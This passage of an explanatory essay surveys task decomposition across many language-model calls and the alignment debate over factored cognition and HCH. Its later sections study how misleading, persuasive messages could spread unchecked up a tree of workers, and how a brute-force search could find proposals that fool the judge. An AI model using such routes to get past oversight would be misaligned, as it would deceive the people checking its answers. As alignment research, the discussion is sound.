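If one call in 1,000 is wrong, the system has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle with k = 1, about a 35% chance with k = 2, and about a 99.9% chance with k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system made every move correctly. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical for very long tasks.

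Voting answers the old worry that small errors accumulate, provided that the right answer to each step is more likely than any wrong one and that errors are largely independent. Both conditions held here. In two runs on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times, although one move in the full run needed 18 votes. Neither condition holds in the high-school activists case, where the evidence pointed to the wrong answer and extra votes would probably have confirmed it.

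The main experiment tests execution but not what the paper calls insight, meaning ideas about how to solve the problem. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the same team had models also decide how to split each problem. Some model calls proposed ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones, plus a rule for combining the answers. Other calls voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on the simpler problems, down to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But long multiplication is so familiar that the models may have had little to discover.

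### Models that write their own split

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split up a wider range of tasks. The top-level call receives the length of the user's text, a short opening passage and instructions for accessing the rest, which is stored as a variable in a Python session. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends them to further model calls and combines the results. The variable works like a pointer in Stuhlmüller's design. Because the calls are made from ordinary code, one short loop can start thousands of them.

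Two of the tests suit this method especially well. In OOLONG, the answer depends on nearly every line of a long text, and in OOLONG-Pairs, it depends on nearly every pair of entries. The scores are out of 100. GPT-5 passed its sub-questions to the smaller GPT-5 mini.

| Set-up | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole text | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
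| Code but no sub-calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of sub-calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Up to two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Up to three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

The method helped on OOLONG-Pairs even though GPT-5 could have read each text in one call. The texts are about 32,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and GPT-5 can take in 272,000. But much of the improvement comes from code alone. On a search task over 1,000 documents, GPT-5 scored 88.0 without sub-calls and 91.3 with one level of them, so delegation added little there.

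The results for deeper trees come closest in this literature to testing question 2, whether larger trees keep getting more capable. GPT-5 improved with every level on OOLONG-Pairs, but Qwen3-Coder did much worse on OOLONG beyond one level. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent syntax errors, which also spoil sub-calls that write their own code. OOLONG has only 50 questions and OOLONG-Pairs only 20, so the small differences mean little. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with the DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 models, also found that too much recursion led to redundant sub-calls, broken output formats and far more tokens.

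Zhang and colleagues also measured how much it matters whether the model or the researchers find the decomposition. They used LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them on its own, 50.6% when it could write code and delegate, and 65.6% when the researchers added hints on how to decompose the problems. In two of the five subjects, the model did worse when it had to find its own decomposition than when it used none. Its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. With the hints it scored 32.0% and 46.0%, so a good decomposition existed in both subjects and the model could carry it out. On chess problems, it rose from 36.6% to 93.0% without hints.

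### Training models to delegate

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that any computable problem can be split recursively, and that doing so can exponentially reduce the context each call needs. Its model hands a subtask to a fresh context and gets back only the result, much as a workspace does. The proof strengthens the talk's point that the set-up can run any algorithm, but neither gives a general way to find a good split.

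Current models don't reliably look for a way to decompose a task. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) tested models on documents longer than their context limit and let them delegate to copies of themselves. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 delegated only sporadically. Sometimes they tried to read the whole document in one context, and sometimes they passed on the original question without splitting it. Opus 4.6 did slightly better, assigning ranges of the document to its helpers. The researchers argue that neither pre-training nor later training as agents teaches models to decompose tasks. They also judged that reinforcement learning on a modest budget would involve too little exploration for a model to discover how, so they fine-tuned Qwen3.6 on a strategy they supplied.

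Other groups more directly train models to decide when to delegate. The method in *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) teaches a model when to solve a task itself, when to delegate parts of it, what to tell the helpers and how to combine their answers. In *Hermes* (2026), a model works on mathematics in contexts of 8,000 tokens each, with up to 56,000 tokens in total. Each helper starts in a fresh context, sees its task and returns a short report. The surrounding software steers the delegation at first, and the model gradually takes over during training. Besides delegating sub-problems, the model can ask for independent attempts at the full problem and for checks of finished solutions, so a good result wouldn't be due to decomposition alone.

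The same uncertainty applies to the most famous recent case of many models working on one problem. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) says the work took 10,000 agents and 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, more than three times the 262,000 hours of the million-workspace tree in the earlier example. Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, adds 17 hours of formal verification, and Leiphone's *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题* describes a loop of construction, correction and verification. But each agent in such a loop could have seen the entire problem, so the proof can't count as a success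 for workers with little context.

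## Why do critics and defenders disagree about whether it can work?

Critics of factored cognition mostly argue that splitting a problem loses information that can't be recovered. Defenders often accept the loss but think it matters less than it seems, because iterated amplification never runs the full tree of subproblems, so the tree can be very inefficient. Much of the argument on the two forums is about which losses extra work can repair.

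### Can workers pass on the context that a problem needs?

Vaniver (2019), a LessWrong writer who had raised doubts about Christiano's plan the year before, suspected that people need a large context to think big thoughts. If an answer can be no longer than a page, or than a person can write in ten minutes, the tree can't return a 300-page report of detailed instructions. Workers could assemble the report from pieces without reading it all, but then nobody oversees the whole report and a bad section can go unnoticed.

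Workers in different branches of a tree also can't talk to each other, and they repeat each other's work. Someone designing a car sketches each part, then changes it after learning what the other parts require. In a tree, the worker on the brakes can't find out what the worker on the suspension needs. Shared memory would partly solve this, and Vaniver thought most human reasoning needs something like it. But shared memory weakens what the post calls the honesty criterion, which requires that each worker's effort go entirely into the question asked and that every message be in plain English where the operator can see it. With shared memory, a worker who answers one question can also change what happens elsewhere in the tree.

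A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams described the same difficulty in 2022. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but in the commenter's experience they have to keep explaining things to each other until their understandings of the task heavily overlap. The best way to solve a problem with a laser is sometimes to change an algorithm, and a hardware problem sometimes disappears once somebody realises that the customer needs something slightly different. The commenter expected a project to collapse if the ten were replaced by a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time.

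Another forum comment compares a mind to a meeting where people sit quietly until somebody suggests an idea they have already tried without success, and then object. In factored cognition, each person presents a report and leaves, so nobody is there to object. A worker can ask whether anyone has tried the idea, but has to think to ask.

Christiano had answered a version of these objections in 2018, in the discussion under Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique of his plan. Yudkowsky, a researcher, doubted that short-lived workers could share deep understanding. Christiano proposed spreading the state across many workers so that none of them has to hold it all. Suppose that, according to a theory, only reality satisfies both condition A and condition B. One worker could represent A and another could represent B. Christiano said it was an open question whether this works, and that it was the question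 he wanted to answer.

He was less worried about links between branches, because a worker who needs to know what happens in another branch can run that entire branch again as a sub-question. Running the full tree this way would be hugely wasteful, but training doesn't require it. This answers the complaint about duplicated work well, but it helps less with the car, because the brakes and suspension depend on each other. Their common parent could organise several rounds of sketches and revisions, but would have to know which details each side needs, and the engineer's point was that people often can't tell in advance.

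Yudkowsky had given calculus as an example of understanding that can't be split up. Christiano replied that anything people can formalise is easy to distribute, because workers can apply the written rules and intuition only helps people reach the same conclusions faster. He accepted that if a scientist's skill depends on taking in a whole hypothesis at once, the tree can't extract it through short questions and has to learn it again from the data. He thought the main question was whether workers without the scientist's training would still find a good way to learn from whatever data they received.

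How much time each worker has probably matters a great deal. One participant in that discussion imagined scientists who each spend a week digesting earlier work and vanish before they can add anything. Another thought a week might be enough if catching up took only a day or two, but expected thirty minutes to be far more constraining.

In a 2025 discussion of whether language models could manage long projects, one commenter proposed a test. Suppose Alice is halfway through a task, and her employer replaces her with Bob, a smart generalist. If Bob can carry on after a short talk with Alice or a look at her notes, the task is "tag-team-able". The commenter thought that some long tasks pass this test, but too few for AI to transform the economy. Someone pointed out in reply that even when a task could in principle be handed over, Alice still has to know which information to keep and which to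 discard.

### Are human organisations good evidence?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that everyday experience of companies was already enough to tell whether factored cognition can work. He described his post as an uncharitable rant that conveyed his intuitions, not his considered opinion, and agreed with a reader's criticism that such rants are deliberately one-sided.

Wentworth calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" because everyone in it has little time and hands work down to underlings. He argues that most real bureaucrats are decent people who try to help, yet bureaucracies still perform badly. He blames a shortage of coordination and of good interfaces, meaning places to divide a problem so that the people on each side can ignore the details on the other. For example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but Wentworth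 would expect an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than the two of them together. Businesses have strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but he sees no good general solution.

He agreed that some problems split well, and gave assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. But he held the plan to a much higher standard because it needs people to split nearly every part of a problem as hard as alignment. If they can't split one part without missing something crucial, that could ruin the result.

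One commenter objected that groups obviously achieve things individuals can't, and said that nearly all companies from the start-up programme Y Combinator that sold for more than $100 million had over 100 employees. Wentworth replied that success often leads to hiring, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. More importantly, a hundred people can work a hundred times as many hours as one person. The question for factored cognition is whether they can succeed when each person does only a small part of the work.

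That reply also applies to the chip factories and the Linux kernel, which another commenter cited as huge systems made of understandable pieces. The people who build them can spend years learning how the pieces fit. One participant in the 2025 discussion added that working bureaucracies need people who will ignore a bad division of labor and do what is useful, and a worker who sees only a sub-question can't do this. So the successes of organisations are weak evidence that the talk's design would work, while their failures are stronger evidence that it wouldn't, unless those failures come from something that a tree of copies would lack.

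Wei Dai argued that the economic theories he had studied rely on people having different interests to explain why firms exist and where markets are inefficient. If everyone in those models wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiencies would disappear, and it would be puzzling why large firms exist. HCH consists of copies of one person, and in theory it has unlimited free labor to use for coordination. Dai was fairly sceptical of HCH, but he thought Wentworth was too confident and hadn't explained why his intuitions should carry over to it.

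Wentworth answered that people can share goals and still not know what to do. A price, for instance, gives people an incentive, but they also learn from it how costly something is elsewhere, which they need to know even if they all want the same outcome. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who were basically aligned but still had plenty of coordination problems. He also thought that companies would spend far more of their budgets on coordinators if hiring more of them could fix these problems, although he gave some weight to the fact that good coordinators are very expensive.

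A commenter supported him with an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates had spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they estimated the infection risk and paid the house $1 per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of infection. This greatly reduced the negotiation, although the housemates already trusted one another to be honest. Dai accepted the example but replied that conflicting interests make such pricing worse, and that detailed, costly work isn't necessarily a problem for a tree with free labor.

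Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, was also more hopeful than Wentworth. He gave three main reasons why a tree of AI systems would differ from a real bureaucracy:

- *Goals.* People in a typical bureaucracy don't seem to share its goals, whereas identical agents would have less office politics. Wentworth asked why simulated people would behave any better. Shah replied that he imagined an AI trained to pursue the task without all the other things humans want, and admitted that producing such an AI might be the hard part.
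- *Protocols.* Designers can work out one elaborate way of cooperating and reuse it in every copy, whereas a human organisation has to train each person. Wentworth accepted this point. He added that if so much depends on it, proposals should give it a more central place and researchers should test it on people now.
- *Size.* After 100 rounds of amplification with two sub-questions per agent, the model approximates a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, about 10³⁰, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can defend any idea by suggesting that things might change at an enormous scale.

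Shah conceded that size only helps if larger groups of short-lived workers do at least slightly better than smaller ones. He expected that they would, since small real teams do better than individuals, and he could picture a group of Shahs doing much better than one once they had time to adapt a protocol. Wentworth also thought a small team of Wentworths would do far better than he does alone, but he expected it to work well mainly because it wouldn't use many copies of him. Their disagreement is therefore about larger groups, whose results Shah said he found much harder to picture.

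Ought's Relay games can't settle the disagreement. Wentworth had heard from a participant that the shared notes were mostly useless and that progress mostly didn't accumulate, until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the problem alone. He said this basically matched Ought's write-up. The two accounts agree that reading the notes was a burden, but the longest relay made progress, and turns lasted ten minutes, not five as he vaguely remembered. Ought also drew a much weaker conclusion than Wentworth, who wrote that the players "utterly failed" to split the problems well. He also recalls telling Christiano in summer 2019 that Ought's upcoming experiments would fail, but the Relay games had ended in November 2018.

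Shah had predicted the difficulty before anyone played. For one hard puzzle, he expected ten-minute turns to take over 50 times as long as he would need alone, which meant more than 250 hours and 1,500 players. He thought the relay would succeed only if one player could solve the puzzle within a single turn. He was more optimistic about a 45-minute problem, though he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the notes and work out the answer. A defender and a critic both expected roughly what happened, so the result gives little reason to prefer either view.

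### Would persuasive but wrong messages spread up the tree?

Even if every worker is honest, Wentworth thinks, the tree could select for bad answers. His argument has four steps:

1. Somewhere deep in the tree, a worker ignores the assigned question and returns a message such as "the person at the top urgently needs to know X", with an argument.
2. The worker above finds the argument convincing, whether or not it is correct, and includes it in the next answer.
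3. An exponentially large tree produces many such messages. When several reach the same worker, the most persuasive has the best chance of going further.
4. The message that reaches the top is therefore the winner of an enormous contest in persuasiveness, which nobody intended to hold.

He adds that well-meaning people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, which makes those answers more persuasive and helps them spread.

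Whether this would matter depends on how many sub-questions workers ask and how often they pass on misleading messages. Suppose each worker asks two sub-questions and independently passes on each misleading message it receives with probability q. If q = 0.4, workers stop these messages faster than the tree's branching adds new ones. On average, only five workers, including the one at the top, could affect the final answer. If one worker in 1,000 writes a misleading message, one reaches the top at most 0.5% of the time, however large the tree is. If q = 0.6, the chance in a very deep tree approaches 56% or slightly more, even if workers write such messages extremely rarely. The threshold between these two cases is q = 1/2 with two sub-questions per worker and 1/6 with six.

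So honest workers aren't enough, but Wentworth's conclusion holds only if q is above the threshold, and for many questions it surely isn't. For example, a worker who asked for 7 × 6 will discard an urgent plea about something else. Open questions, such as which approach to take to a problem, are riskier because almost any argument could be relevant. Stuhlmüller's preference for short answers should help.

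Workers can also lower q by asking others to check a message. This works less well when the agents are identical, which Shah counts as an advantage, because an argument that fools one copy will probably fool the copies that check it. The contest in step 3 favours such arguments. Distillation could make this worse, because a model trained on the tree's answers might repeat a successful message in every later tree.

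Shah agreed that this kind of selection could become a major problem, but saw no good evidence from real organisations that it is enough by itself to make teams useless. Wentworth wasn't certain either. He didn't think it would cripple a society of his own copies, because they would be looking out for it, but he was much more pessimistic about most other people. When a commenter suggested giving the workers a laboratory, Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic if they could run experiments. A failed experiment can stop a persuasive message even when every worker believes it, but many questions people would want to ask HCH can't be tested with a quick experiment.

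### Can the system find good decompositions and recognise them?

The plan is attractive partly because the system can help improve itself by answering questions such as "Was this a good way to split that question?" Vaniver doubted that the answers would be reliable. It is possible to check how many golf balls fit in a Boeing 737, but much harder to check which style of thinking estimates such numbers best. A system that uses its current style to judge that style may rate it highly even if it is poor. The alternative, trying many styles to see which ones work, could take so many attempts that the system becomes uncompetitive.

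Changing the style gradually is also hard, because two methods may each work when every worker follows the same one, while a mixture fails. A fair test of a new method would therefore require every worker in the tree to use it. The system could include the method in each question, but Vaniver thought that training workers to follow any advice in a question would create a serious security hole.

Tests with hidden answers could partly settle the disagreement. Ajeya Cotra had proposed "sandwiching" experiments, in which people without expert knowledge try to get expert-quality work from a model that has that knowledge. A commenter under Wentworth's post described these as a general way to assess alignment methods, with researchers withholding the correct answers, letting people use any method, and then checking the results. Researchers could compare ways of splitting problems on hundreds of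 questions like the one about golf balls. This would provide some ground truth for Vaniver's question, but only for kinds of problems where somebody already knows the answers.

In another exchange, Wentworth argued that if the people at the top don't know which questions to ask, they won't be able to tell from watching HCH work that it has missed one. Anyone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud probably can't identify a person who can. A commenter replied that HCH could spend over 99% of its effort on robustness. The person at the top could forward the original question unchanged to many teams, which would try different approaches and criticise each other's work. A careful group might then admit its limits instead of returning a wrong answer. Wentworth answered that even the original wording may not express what the person wants, and that software teams often solve the wrong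 problem after their boss has explained the whole task. He also granted that the same argument applies to people's own reasoning, where nobody has an outside check either. The commenter thought the objection was stronger against systems that researchers could actually train, which couldn't support such elaborate arrangements.

Rafael Harth made the most detailed case against HCH in a sequence of posts in 2020 and 2021. He argued that people don't split a problem once and then solve the parts. They ask something, learn from the answer, and use what they have learned to ask something better. As a simple model, he supposed that each answer increases a person's progress by a fraction c of the progress so far. After t questions, progress has grown by a factor of

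(1 + c)ᵗ.

Harth compared someone at the top of an HCH tree, who has an hour, with one person who thinks for a hundred years. The person in the tree gets much better answers but can ask only a few questions. Suppose each answer increases progress by 10% and there is time for 60 of them. Progress grows about 300-fold. The long-lived thinker might gain only a thousandth as much from each question, or 0.01%, but after a million questions progress has grown by a factor of about 10⁴³. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how the number of questions can matter more than the quality of each answer.

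Harth therefore concluded that there is a limit to how hard a problem HCH can solve. Workers who receive perfect answers can give perfect answers themselves until the problem is so hard that, even with perfect help, nobody has enough time to understand it. Asking the tree which questions to ask wouldn't remove this limit, because finding the ideal questions may be about as hard as solving the problem. He also pointed out that people get stuck, which shouldn't happen if a useful next sub-problem were always easy to find.

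Stuhlmüller's design partly avoids this limit, since a new worker can take over a workspace halfway through and continue asking and answering questions after the previous worker's turn ends. But the new worker has to recover the previous worker's understanding from written notes. Harth treats this as a separate handicap, because every insight has to be written down and then understood again from the text. Relay players had the same problem. Harth also considered a stronger version of HCH, in which workers can return to the same helpers and refer others to them. He thought this would help with missing context but not with his other objections.

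He leaned towards thinking HCH would not be superintelligent unless it could use brute force. He was more hopeful about debate, a related proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In debate, the AI systems can use all their ability to find a good decomposition, and the judge only has to follow it, whereas HCH has to find the decomposition itself.

Shah, who summarizes such work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed with most of Harth's analysis but didn't think it should exclude brute force. With even a billion workers, he wouldn't expect the reasoning to resemble one person's thinking, and trying huge numbers of possibilities becomes much more feasible. He guessed that imperfect distillation might multiply the number of rounds needed by 100, which still seemed reasonable to him.

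Christiano had also suggested that a brute-force search through people's guesses could replace a flash of insight. He acknowledged that a powerful search may find a proposal that defeats the judging process. Suppose one proposal in a million is right and the judge always accepts it, but the judge also wrongly accepts one in 100,000 of the others. About ten out of eleven accepted proposals are then wrong, and a longer search doesn't improve the ratio. Brute force therefore helps only if the tree can judge proposals far more reliably than it can invent them, and Christiano said that secure judging was the remaining problem.

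Harth gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show that people who hadn't studied the material, working for 30 minutes each, could do something like solve the hardest exercise in a textbook. Before writing the sequence, he would have said 50% to 60%. Shah didn't expect a small group to manage this without extra tricks either. He didn't think Ought expected it, since it had been discussing ways to reach larger trees from early on. He thought Ought chose tasks where success would support a case for safety, but failure wouldn't show that factored cognition can't work.

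If Shah is right, a failure with 40 or 100 people is weak evidence about 10³⁰ copies of a trained model. But this makes the defenders' position hard to test, because the method's main advantage would appear at a size that no group of people can reach. Trying elaborate protocols on people now, as Wentworth requests, is a more practical test, since a good protocol should already make a small tree of people do better than the same people would without the protocol.
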